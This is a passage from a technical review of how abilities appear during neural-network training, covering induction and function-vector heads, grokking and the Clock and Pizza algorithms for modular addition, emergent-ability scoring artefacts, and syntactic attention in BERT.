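where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar h_{\text{task}}$ is the head's average output for the task.

The top 2% of heads on this score barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven models the two groups had no heads in common. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This could have misled earlier ablation studies, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model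 the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in the larger models, though the margin shrank with size. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. The exclusion rule also narrows the conclusion, because it exempts any head that is among the best at both tasks. The test therefore applies only to induction heads that do little else.

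More recent ablations fit this division fairly well. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training or use the same layers repeatedly. Over a context of 4,096 tokens, the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually overtook it. These models also depended more on induction heads for few-shot tasks than an ordinary model did, so the balance can differ between architectures.

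Results from removing induction heads in small models depend on how many heads one removes:

- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of them at once. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing as many other heads had little effect.
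- *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models. The effect on a copying task was clear in three models but weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage.

The second test probably underestimates the contribution of induction heads, because the remaining heads compensated easily in the network that Singh and colleagues studied. The MLP result is harder to dismiss, and is a reason not to credit attention with the whole ability.

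### Training a model with less reason to copy

These ablations don't show whether induction heads helped the function-vector heads to develop, but Yin and Steinhardt found signs that they did. In the Pythia family of models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which declined as their new role developed. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads were strong. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

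Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this kind of claim by training a billion-parameter model on ordinary text while ignoring the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the data. The model still received them as input but was not trained to predict them, so the training signal for copying was much weaker.

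After 5,000 steps, a normally trained model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3%. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to the choice of tokens, not their number. The altered model never showed the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues had described.

The altered model still learned few-shot tasks. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying one, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored higher than the normal one, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Under this stricter test, both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

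However, the altered model could still copy to some extent. At the end of training, it was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences, and it still had some weak induction heads, which may have been enough to help it learn other abilities. A harsher version of the training, which also ignored near-repetitions, reduced the accuracy by 89%. When the answers were kept out of the examples, the model trained this way still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed, though it was usually worse under the standard test. The main comparison used one random seed, with two further runs and a larger pair of models as supporting evidence.

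A model of this size therefore needs neither a full-strength induction circuit nor its sudden formation for few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues also split up the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the benefit of a longer context. In the normal model, this benefit rose suddenly when measured over all tokens, but not when measured only over tokens that copying could not predict. Induction heads thus explain a sudden gain in copying, while other forms of in-context learning can develop gradually. Copying is common enough in ordinary text for this gain to show up in the average loss.

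### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning after acquiring it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues again used labelled characters, but gave each of 12,800 classes a permanent label. Every prompt still contained a labelled example from the right class, so the network could either read the answer from the prompt or remember it from training.

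The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to see whether the network followed the prompt or used the labels it had learned in training. Early in training, it followed the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, it shifted towards the learned labels, and eventually it used only those. Even then, it could give the right label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, so it was not simply recalling the label.

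The second-layer heads hardly changed during this shift. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began to attend to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. Every checkpoint from after the circuit first formed still behaved as it had with its own second layer. The same second-layer heads therefore served both strategies, and it would be misleading to call them induction heads at the end of training.

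Sharing heads also let one strategy help the other. When the data made remembered labels useless, the network spent a long time on a plateau. It picked up in-context learning quickly if it was given a fixed second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data. That network had used in-context learning earlier in its training, so the researchers also tried second layers from a run where in-context learning could never have worked. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Competition alone, as in the race between circuits in the Markov-chain experiments, would not explain this.

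A small model of the loss reproduces both effects:

$$L=\big(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2 .$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer, $a$ for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and $d$ for its role in using remembered labels. Stars mark the target values, and adjacent vectors denote their tensor product. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$ nonzero. Because $d$ is larger and slower to learn, $a$ grows first. But as long as $\mu$ is positive, the loss can reach zero only through $d$, so $a$ eventually shrinks back to zero.

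With $\mu=0$, the faster strategy would have no disadvantage and should last. Singh and colleagues looked for a change in the data that would have the same effect. In the original prompts, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder. When they used the identical drawing, in-context learning appeared and did not fade. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers. By the end of training, in-context learning had only begun to decline in the unmodified run and showed no sign of decline in the modified run.

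## Small models that learn a rule long after memorising the examples

In grokking, a network gains a new ability long after it has memorised its training examples, whereas induction heads form while a model can still lower its training loss by using them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this delay in transformers with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, trained to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

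In the best-known run, the table was for division modulo 97 (arithmetic on the remainders left after dividing by 97). The network trained on half of the entries and came close to 100% accuracy on them within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved little until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The published curve looks abrupt because its axis marks the steps in powers of ten. On an ordinary axis the improvement would take up most of the run, so this example is better evidence of a long delay than of a sudden change.

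Less data makes the delay longer. When the network trained on about 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, each further cut of 1% increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On some tables, the network memorised the training entries but did not generalise within the allotted steps. This happened for $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97 even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

### Addition as rotation

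Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their task was addition modulo 113, with the two numbers and an equals sign as input. The transformer had one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, a 128-dimensional residual stream and no layer normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, using all of these pairs in every epoch. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

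The trained network treats numbers as rotations. Its embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, for a few whole-number frequencies $k$. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine the two inputs by the standard addition formulas:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

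The output matrices apply a similar formula once more, so that each candidate answer $c$ gets a logit of roughly

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

with a positive weight $\alpha_k$ for each frequency. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With a modulus of 5, the calculation is short enough to follow by hand. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 has the cosine and sine (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 has (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. This is the point at 144 degrees, which represents 2. With equal weights on both available frequencies, the logits are as follows.

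| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The second frequency matters more when the modulus is large. With 113 numbers on the circle, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the correct answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

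The addition formulas require products of a term that depends on $a$ and a term that depends on $b$. Adding embeddings doesn't produce these products, but attention can. At the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between the two numbers, so its weight on $a$ also depends on $b$. The head multiplies this weight by what its OV circuit copies, which gives the required products. Two of the four heads worked this way, each mainly at one frequency, and the other two appeared only to amplify the embeddings. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

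To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. The loss rose substantially when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They also separated the MLP layer's activity into the ten directions that the account uses (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) and the rest. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while keeping only the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since the loss was already about 0.0000002, but they show that the network needs almost nothing outside the proposed algorithm. The standard account of induction heads did much worse on a comparable test, even in a two-layer model.

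Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

### Two losses that change before the test result

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to track how much of it was present at each checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the terms in $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ for the key frequencies, plus a constant. It measures how well the rule would work alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the logits, and it measures how well the network would do by memorisation alone.

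| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed for 8,000 epochs. Meanwhile the excluded loss rose, which means the network was starting to rely on the rule even for pairs it had already memorised. The test result changed late because the memorised component was still adding wrong answers on unseen pairs. During clean-up, the network shed that component and the sum of its squared weights fell sharply.

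Experiments with different training procedures support this order of events. Without weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, the network did not generalise and its excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. The network did generalise when trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, instead of weight decay. It did not generalise with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, perhaps because this penalty discourages spreading a computation over many neurons.

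The two measures are hard to use as a warning system because they require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. One can avoid this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest, but one would still have to know beforehand that the network was going to use rotations. The measures also don't predict when the test loss will drop. Under Zhao's four tests, the modular-addition circuit has strong evidence from ablation but no formula for the threshold.

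### Why the rule displaces the memorised answers

If the training loss is already close to zero, something other than better predictions must favour the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that it is the cost of large weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}P^2,$$

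where $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss and $P$ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Suppose a generalising circuit needs a norm of 20 for logits that a memorising circuit produces with a norm of 30. The penalties are then $200\alpha$ and $450\alpha$. Training can lower the total by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second, even if both already fit every example.

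This explains why the rule wins in the end, but the delay also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises the examples. Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits and trained only their strengths, $w_G$ and $w_M$. They slowed the generalising table by writing its strength as a product of two numbers, one of which started much smaller than its counterpart for the memorising table. Small products of this kind also cause the wait near a saddle. On unseen inputs the memorising table gave confident wrong answers, so the right answer scored highest only once $w_G$ exceeded $w_M$. The simulation reproduced grokking. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables learned at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

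The theory also predicts a critical dataset size at which the two circuits should be equally efficient, and above which the generalising circuit should be more efficient. This is because a memorising circuit has to store each additional example, whereas a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for it. Varma and colleagues checked this difference on modular addition by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and selecting others that used almost nothing but the rotation algorithm. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but the generalising networks did not.

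From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which they called ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The theory had also predicted this, since the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. Ordinary forgetting, in which new examples overwrite old ones, would not obviously explain the drop, since the second stage contained no new examples.

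Their other prediction was semi-grokking, where evenly matched circuits leave the network with middling accuracy. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. The theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

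In the Markov-chain experiments, an early lead could determine which circuit dominated. Weight decay can reverse such a lead, but it cannot fully explain grokking, because the famous run on division modulo 97 used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may similarly favour efficient circuits.

Grokking also occurs in models other than transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Since linear regression has no attention heads or layers to connect, late generalisation alone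 is poor evidence that a circuit has formed. The evidence for a circuit in modular addition comes from the ablations and progress measures.

### Different algorithms for the same sum

Networks with perfect accuracy on modular addition can also use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary transformers trained to add modulo 59 with versions whose attention weights were constant. The ordinary ones typically used the rotation method, which the paper calls the Clock. The constant-attention versions, in which a head cannot multiply one input by the other, used a method called the Pizza.

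A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two embeddings. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends on $a+b$. The network can find the line with absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. Its logits have the form

$$\big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is the Clock formula with an extra factor. For each circle in one network, this formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

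The extra factor is a weakness because it vanishes when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks used several circles with different spacings, which reduced this problem. In the network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

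To find out what determines which method a network learns, they mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. At a fixed width, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock within a narrow range of proportions, and wider networks needed more learned attention to use the Clock. All the networks in this comparison answered every validation question correctly, so the change of algorithm was not visible in their accuracy.

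Many networks used neither method in its standard form. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that formed nearly exact circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The sweep included unusual attention settings, so these shares do not represent ordinary transformers.

Restricted loss, one of the progress measures, could track the growth of either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm without showing which one the network is learning. It keeps only the terms in $a+b$. For a Pizza network, these terms are the Clock formula multiplied by about 0.64, the average of the Pizza's extra factor over all pairs of inputs.

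### Learning to take two steps

A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this with invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random facts and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000. The training data also included many two-step combinations, but these drew on only 95% of the facts. The other 5%, the reserved facts, appeared only on their own.

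With 7.2 two-step training examples for each unreserved fact, the network fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new combinations of unreserved facts had reached at most 9.2% by then, but was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. The network still failed completely on combinations of reserved facts after 2 million steps.

The proportion of two-step examples affected the delay much more than the amount of data did. With 18 two-step examples for each fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data, so the delay nearly disappeared. Adding more entities at a fixed proportion did not change the pattern.

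Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit using the logit lens and patching at checkpoints throughout training. The logit lens multiplies the stream at an intermediate layer by the final output matrix to show which token the stream most resembles. In the finished network, the lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the stream at the first relation ("wife") represents the intermediate entity, Michelle. The stream at the second relation represents "born in". Layers 5 to 8 use both to look up the second fact.

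Michelle was already present at layer 5 when grokking began, but replacing that part of the stream at that point had little effect on the answer. The effect grew smoothly during grokking, and the second relation became clearer at layer 5. The network had therefore already learned the first lookup when grokking began and was slow to learn the second.

These results fit the efficiency argument. At 7.2 examples for each fact, a network that memorised everything would have to store the 40,000 single facts and some 274,000 combinations, about 314,000 items in total. The two-step circuit needs at most 80,000, because it stores each fact at most once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. Adding more combinations increases what the memorising network must store but doesn't raise the circuit's limit. Stronger weight decay also made grokking faster.

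The need for two copies explains the failure on reserved facts. These never served as a second step in training, so nothing in training pushed the network to store them in the upper layers. When Wang and colleagues tested the reserved facts, the right intermediate entity still appeared at layer 5, but the next lookup failed. They then trained a network whose first four layers shared their weights with the last four, so both steps could use one stored copy. This network learned to combine reserved facts, though much more slowly than the others.

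In another experiment, the network had to compare two entities on an attribute, for example answering "younger" for age. The data covered 1,000 entities and 20 attributes. The network again generalised only after grokking, but this time it also succeeded on reserved facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in layers 0 to 5, then compared them in layers 5 to 8. Because both lookups used the same layers, one copy of each fact was enough. The ordinary composition circuit, however, is only partly rule-like, because it works on new combinations of some facts but not others.

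Later work has questioned how much grokking adds. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with shared weights on the same kind of invented facts. The networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right intermediate entity began to appear consistently for combinations of reserved facts, but accuracy on these combinations stabilised only after a million steps.

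He and colleagues then added training examples that paired each reserved fact with an unreserved one, in both the first and the second position. Within 300,000 steps, the right intermediate entity appeared in the middle layers whenever the model answered a combination of reserved facts correctly. They conclude that the two-step path forms early for the well-practised facts, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it. This fits the slow growth that Wang and colleagues measured. However, the claim that the paths are identical rests on the logit lens, which shows what the stream contains but not whether the output depends on it.

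If the extra examples used reserved facts only in the second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the intermediate entity no longer appeared when the networks answered correctly. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The difference in mechanism affected later learning. After fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts, networks with the two-step path could immediately use a new fact as the first step. The fake-grokked networks memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

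Even the better networks failed when the new fact was the second step, although they found the right intermediate entity. Sharing weights between layers therefore did not produce a general procedure for chaining facts. These results may not extend to ordinary transformers, which have a separate set of weights in each layer.

### Repeated data, single tasks and weight decay

Grokking requires a period in which the training loss is low and the test loss is high. The modular-addition network had such a period because it was trained on the same 3,800 pairs thousands of times. When trained on 60% or more of all possible pairs, it generalised at once. Language models usually train on far more varied text and cannot fit it perfectly, so they may never reach a comparable point where memorisation is complete and only the weight penalty is left to reduce.

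Weight decay may still favour efficient circuits in a language model, but Varma and colleagues note that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit fits the data. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. The sharp change in modular addition depends on there being only two groups of circuits, inefficient ones that the model learns quickly and efficient ones that it learns slowly. A model with many intermediate circuits could gradually replace memorised answers with rules.

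Similar limits apply to two-step reasoning. The experiments used thousands of controlled combinations of invented facts, while ordinary text may only rarely combine a given fact with others. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of combinations to individual facts largely determined how fast the rule appeared, so a language model might learn to chain common facts early and rare ones late or never.

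Some abrupt changes still occur when no training example is repeated. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition with new random numbers at every step. The training and test losses fell together, with a separate drop as the network learned each digit of the answer. They also trained a two-layer attention-only model to continue repeated sequences. With new sequences at every step, both losses dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. With only 512 sequences to learn from, the model memorised them first, and the drop in test loss came later.

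## What records of language-model training show

Language models rarely show the long gap between memorising and generalising that makes grokking easy to spot. Researchers have to track test scores to find sudden changes during training, but some scoring methods make gradual improvement look sudden.

### Jumps made by the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of the sudden abilities reported in larger models arose in this way. They start from a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, for example as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with a negative $\alpha$. The probability of getting one token right is then

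$$p(N)=e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

and if errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right is $p^L$. Take an answer of ten tokens. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 5 to 3 to 1, but exact-match accuracy goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A further rise in $p$ to 0.99 takes it to 90%.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model with $p=0.5$ would probably get none right, so it would seem to lack the skill.

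Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as model size increased. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of tokens that would need editing, and larger test sets showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also reviewed published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the jumps that others had marked by hand appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

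This argument does not rule out sudden changes inside the models. It assumes that loss per token changes smoothly, and a smooth line through four model sizes could miss a sharp change between two of them. It also compares separate models, so it applies less to the checkpoints of a single run.

### Thresholds under continuous scores

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes using scores that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their test results against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, results improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems,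 every model did no better than guessing until its loss had fallen to about 2.2.

For the examination questions, they repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option also stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score, which is the sum of squared errors in the probabilities, improved before the threshold but was still no better than the $0.75^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75$ that a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but had not learned the right ones.

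So the threshold is not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but after it the results climbed gradually rather than jumping. Du and colleagues saved checkpoints of their three largest runs only about every 43 billion tokens, which is about 17 times the span over which induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues. Checkpoints that far apart would miss an event of that kind. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models.

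*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random seed. It scores addition models by their largest loss on any token of the answer. This measure is continuous, but the scores still fall into separate clusters. If a skill is close to all-or-nothing in each network, a model family with one network per size could show a jump because one run happened to succeed where the next smaller one failed. Training several seeds at each size would distinguish this kind of chance result from a real threshold in size, but few laboratories can afford that for large models.

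*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time within one training run. Because they changed together, the jump is less likely to be an artefact of any one measure, but the result doesn't show which internal change caused it.

### Sudden changes under a smooth loss

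A language model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns everything in jumps. Suppose it learns 100 skills one after another, each taking 100 steps and lowering the loss by 0.01. The average loss falls in a straight line over the 10,000 steps, although the model learns each skill in only 1% of the run.

Average loss can hide sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens over five training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, the loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, and these changes recurred at consistent points across the runs.

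A single prediction can depend on several skills, however, so Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also split the loss by direction in the space of weights. Their method, POLCA, first finds directions in which the loss surface curves strongly. Between two checkpoints $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, it credits direction $b$ with a change in the loss on example $x$ of roughly

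$$\big\langle b,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)\big\rangle\,\big\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle ,$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how sensitive the example is to movement in that direction, and the second how far training moved. Adding these terms up over the run gives one curve for every example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

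Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, which the network learned at different times, but it did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry, compared with 97% in the purest cluster found with POLCA. They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. After filtering, 26 directions remained, and 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

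It is harder to say whether these skills arrived suddenly. In the addition model, 36% of the POLCA clusters had curves that bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a sharpest bend, so this count shows when the changes happened but doesn't measure how abrupt they were. The curves that Kangaslahti and colleagues plot for selected clusters do contain sudden drops. However, a drop along one direction may not change the prediction, because movement along other directions can cancel it.

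The method also needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and a curvature calculation that takes a lot of compute. Nobody has yet applied it to a large model.

### Syntactic attention before grammar

Connecting a sudden change in behaviour with a circuit requires knowing when each appeared. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked both in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this specialisation by how often the heads' attention identified the word that another word grammatically depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability,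 so guessing would score 50%.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply only after that, while the loss was still falling. The sharp changes remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

The order of events suggests that the model needs the attention pattern for grammar, and they tested this by interfering with it during training. They added a term to the loss,

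$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j),$$

where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

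| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the sharp rise in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Smeared keys gave the same kind of evidence for induction heads, but this result comes from a model of practical size trained on ordinary text. The penalised model still scored 67%, well above chance, so it must have handled much of the grammar in other ways. Rewarding the pattern did not improve the BLiMP score, and seeds with more syntactic attention did not have better grammar. The model seems to need some syntactic attention, but adding more beyond that does not help.

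The penalised model also improved suddenly at around step 6,000, earlier than the normal one, apparently because it had found a different strategy. Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at various times to see whether the two strategies compete. When they lifted it well before step 6,000, syntactic attention still formed, sometimes sooner and more strongly than usual. When they lifted it much later, the sharp rise never came. Lifting it in the middle of the change produced the worst models.

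The main limitation is that Chen and colleagues measured only where the heads attend and did not trace the path from syntactic attention to the output.

### Recall circuits and the wait before facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how a model gets from a person's name to a fact about them. They trained an eight-layer decoder-only transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on biographies worded in ways it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by remembering sentences.

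The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level expected of a model with no information about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for example, that level would be $\ln 200\approx5.3$. The model began to link people to their own attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

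Zucchet and colleagues expected a circuit with three stages, based on earlier work on such models. In this circuit, early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers retrieve stored information about that person, and late attention moves the relevant attribute to the position where the model must predict it. Until the late attention works, the training signal from an error in predicting the birthplace does not reach the name, so the MLP layers cannot learn efficiently what to store.

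Researchers saved a model at different points in its training, including a plateau during which its score stopped improving, and imposed its attention patterns on a new model trained from scratch. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster the new model learned. Patterns from after the plateau eliminated the new model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, because by then attention had moved away from names and towards words such as "born in". So the attention circuit was improving during the plateau, and the lack of it was holding the model back.

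That is strong evidence about attention as a whole, but not about any particular head. The same three phases also appeared in recurrent networks, which pass information along the text without attention. The route from name to attribute is apparently what matters, and attention heads are only one way to build it. The researchers also mention a simpler reason for part of the wait: a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person.

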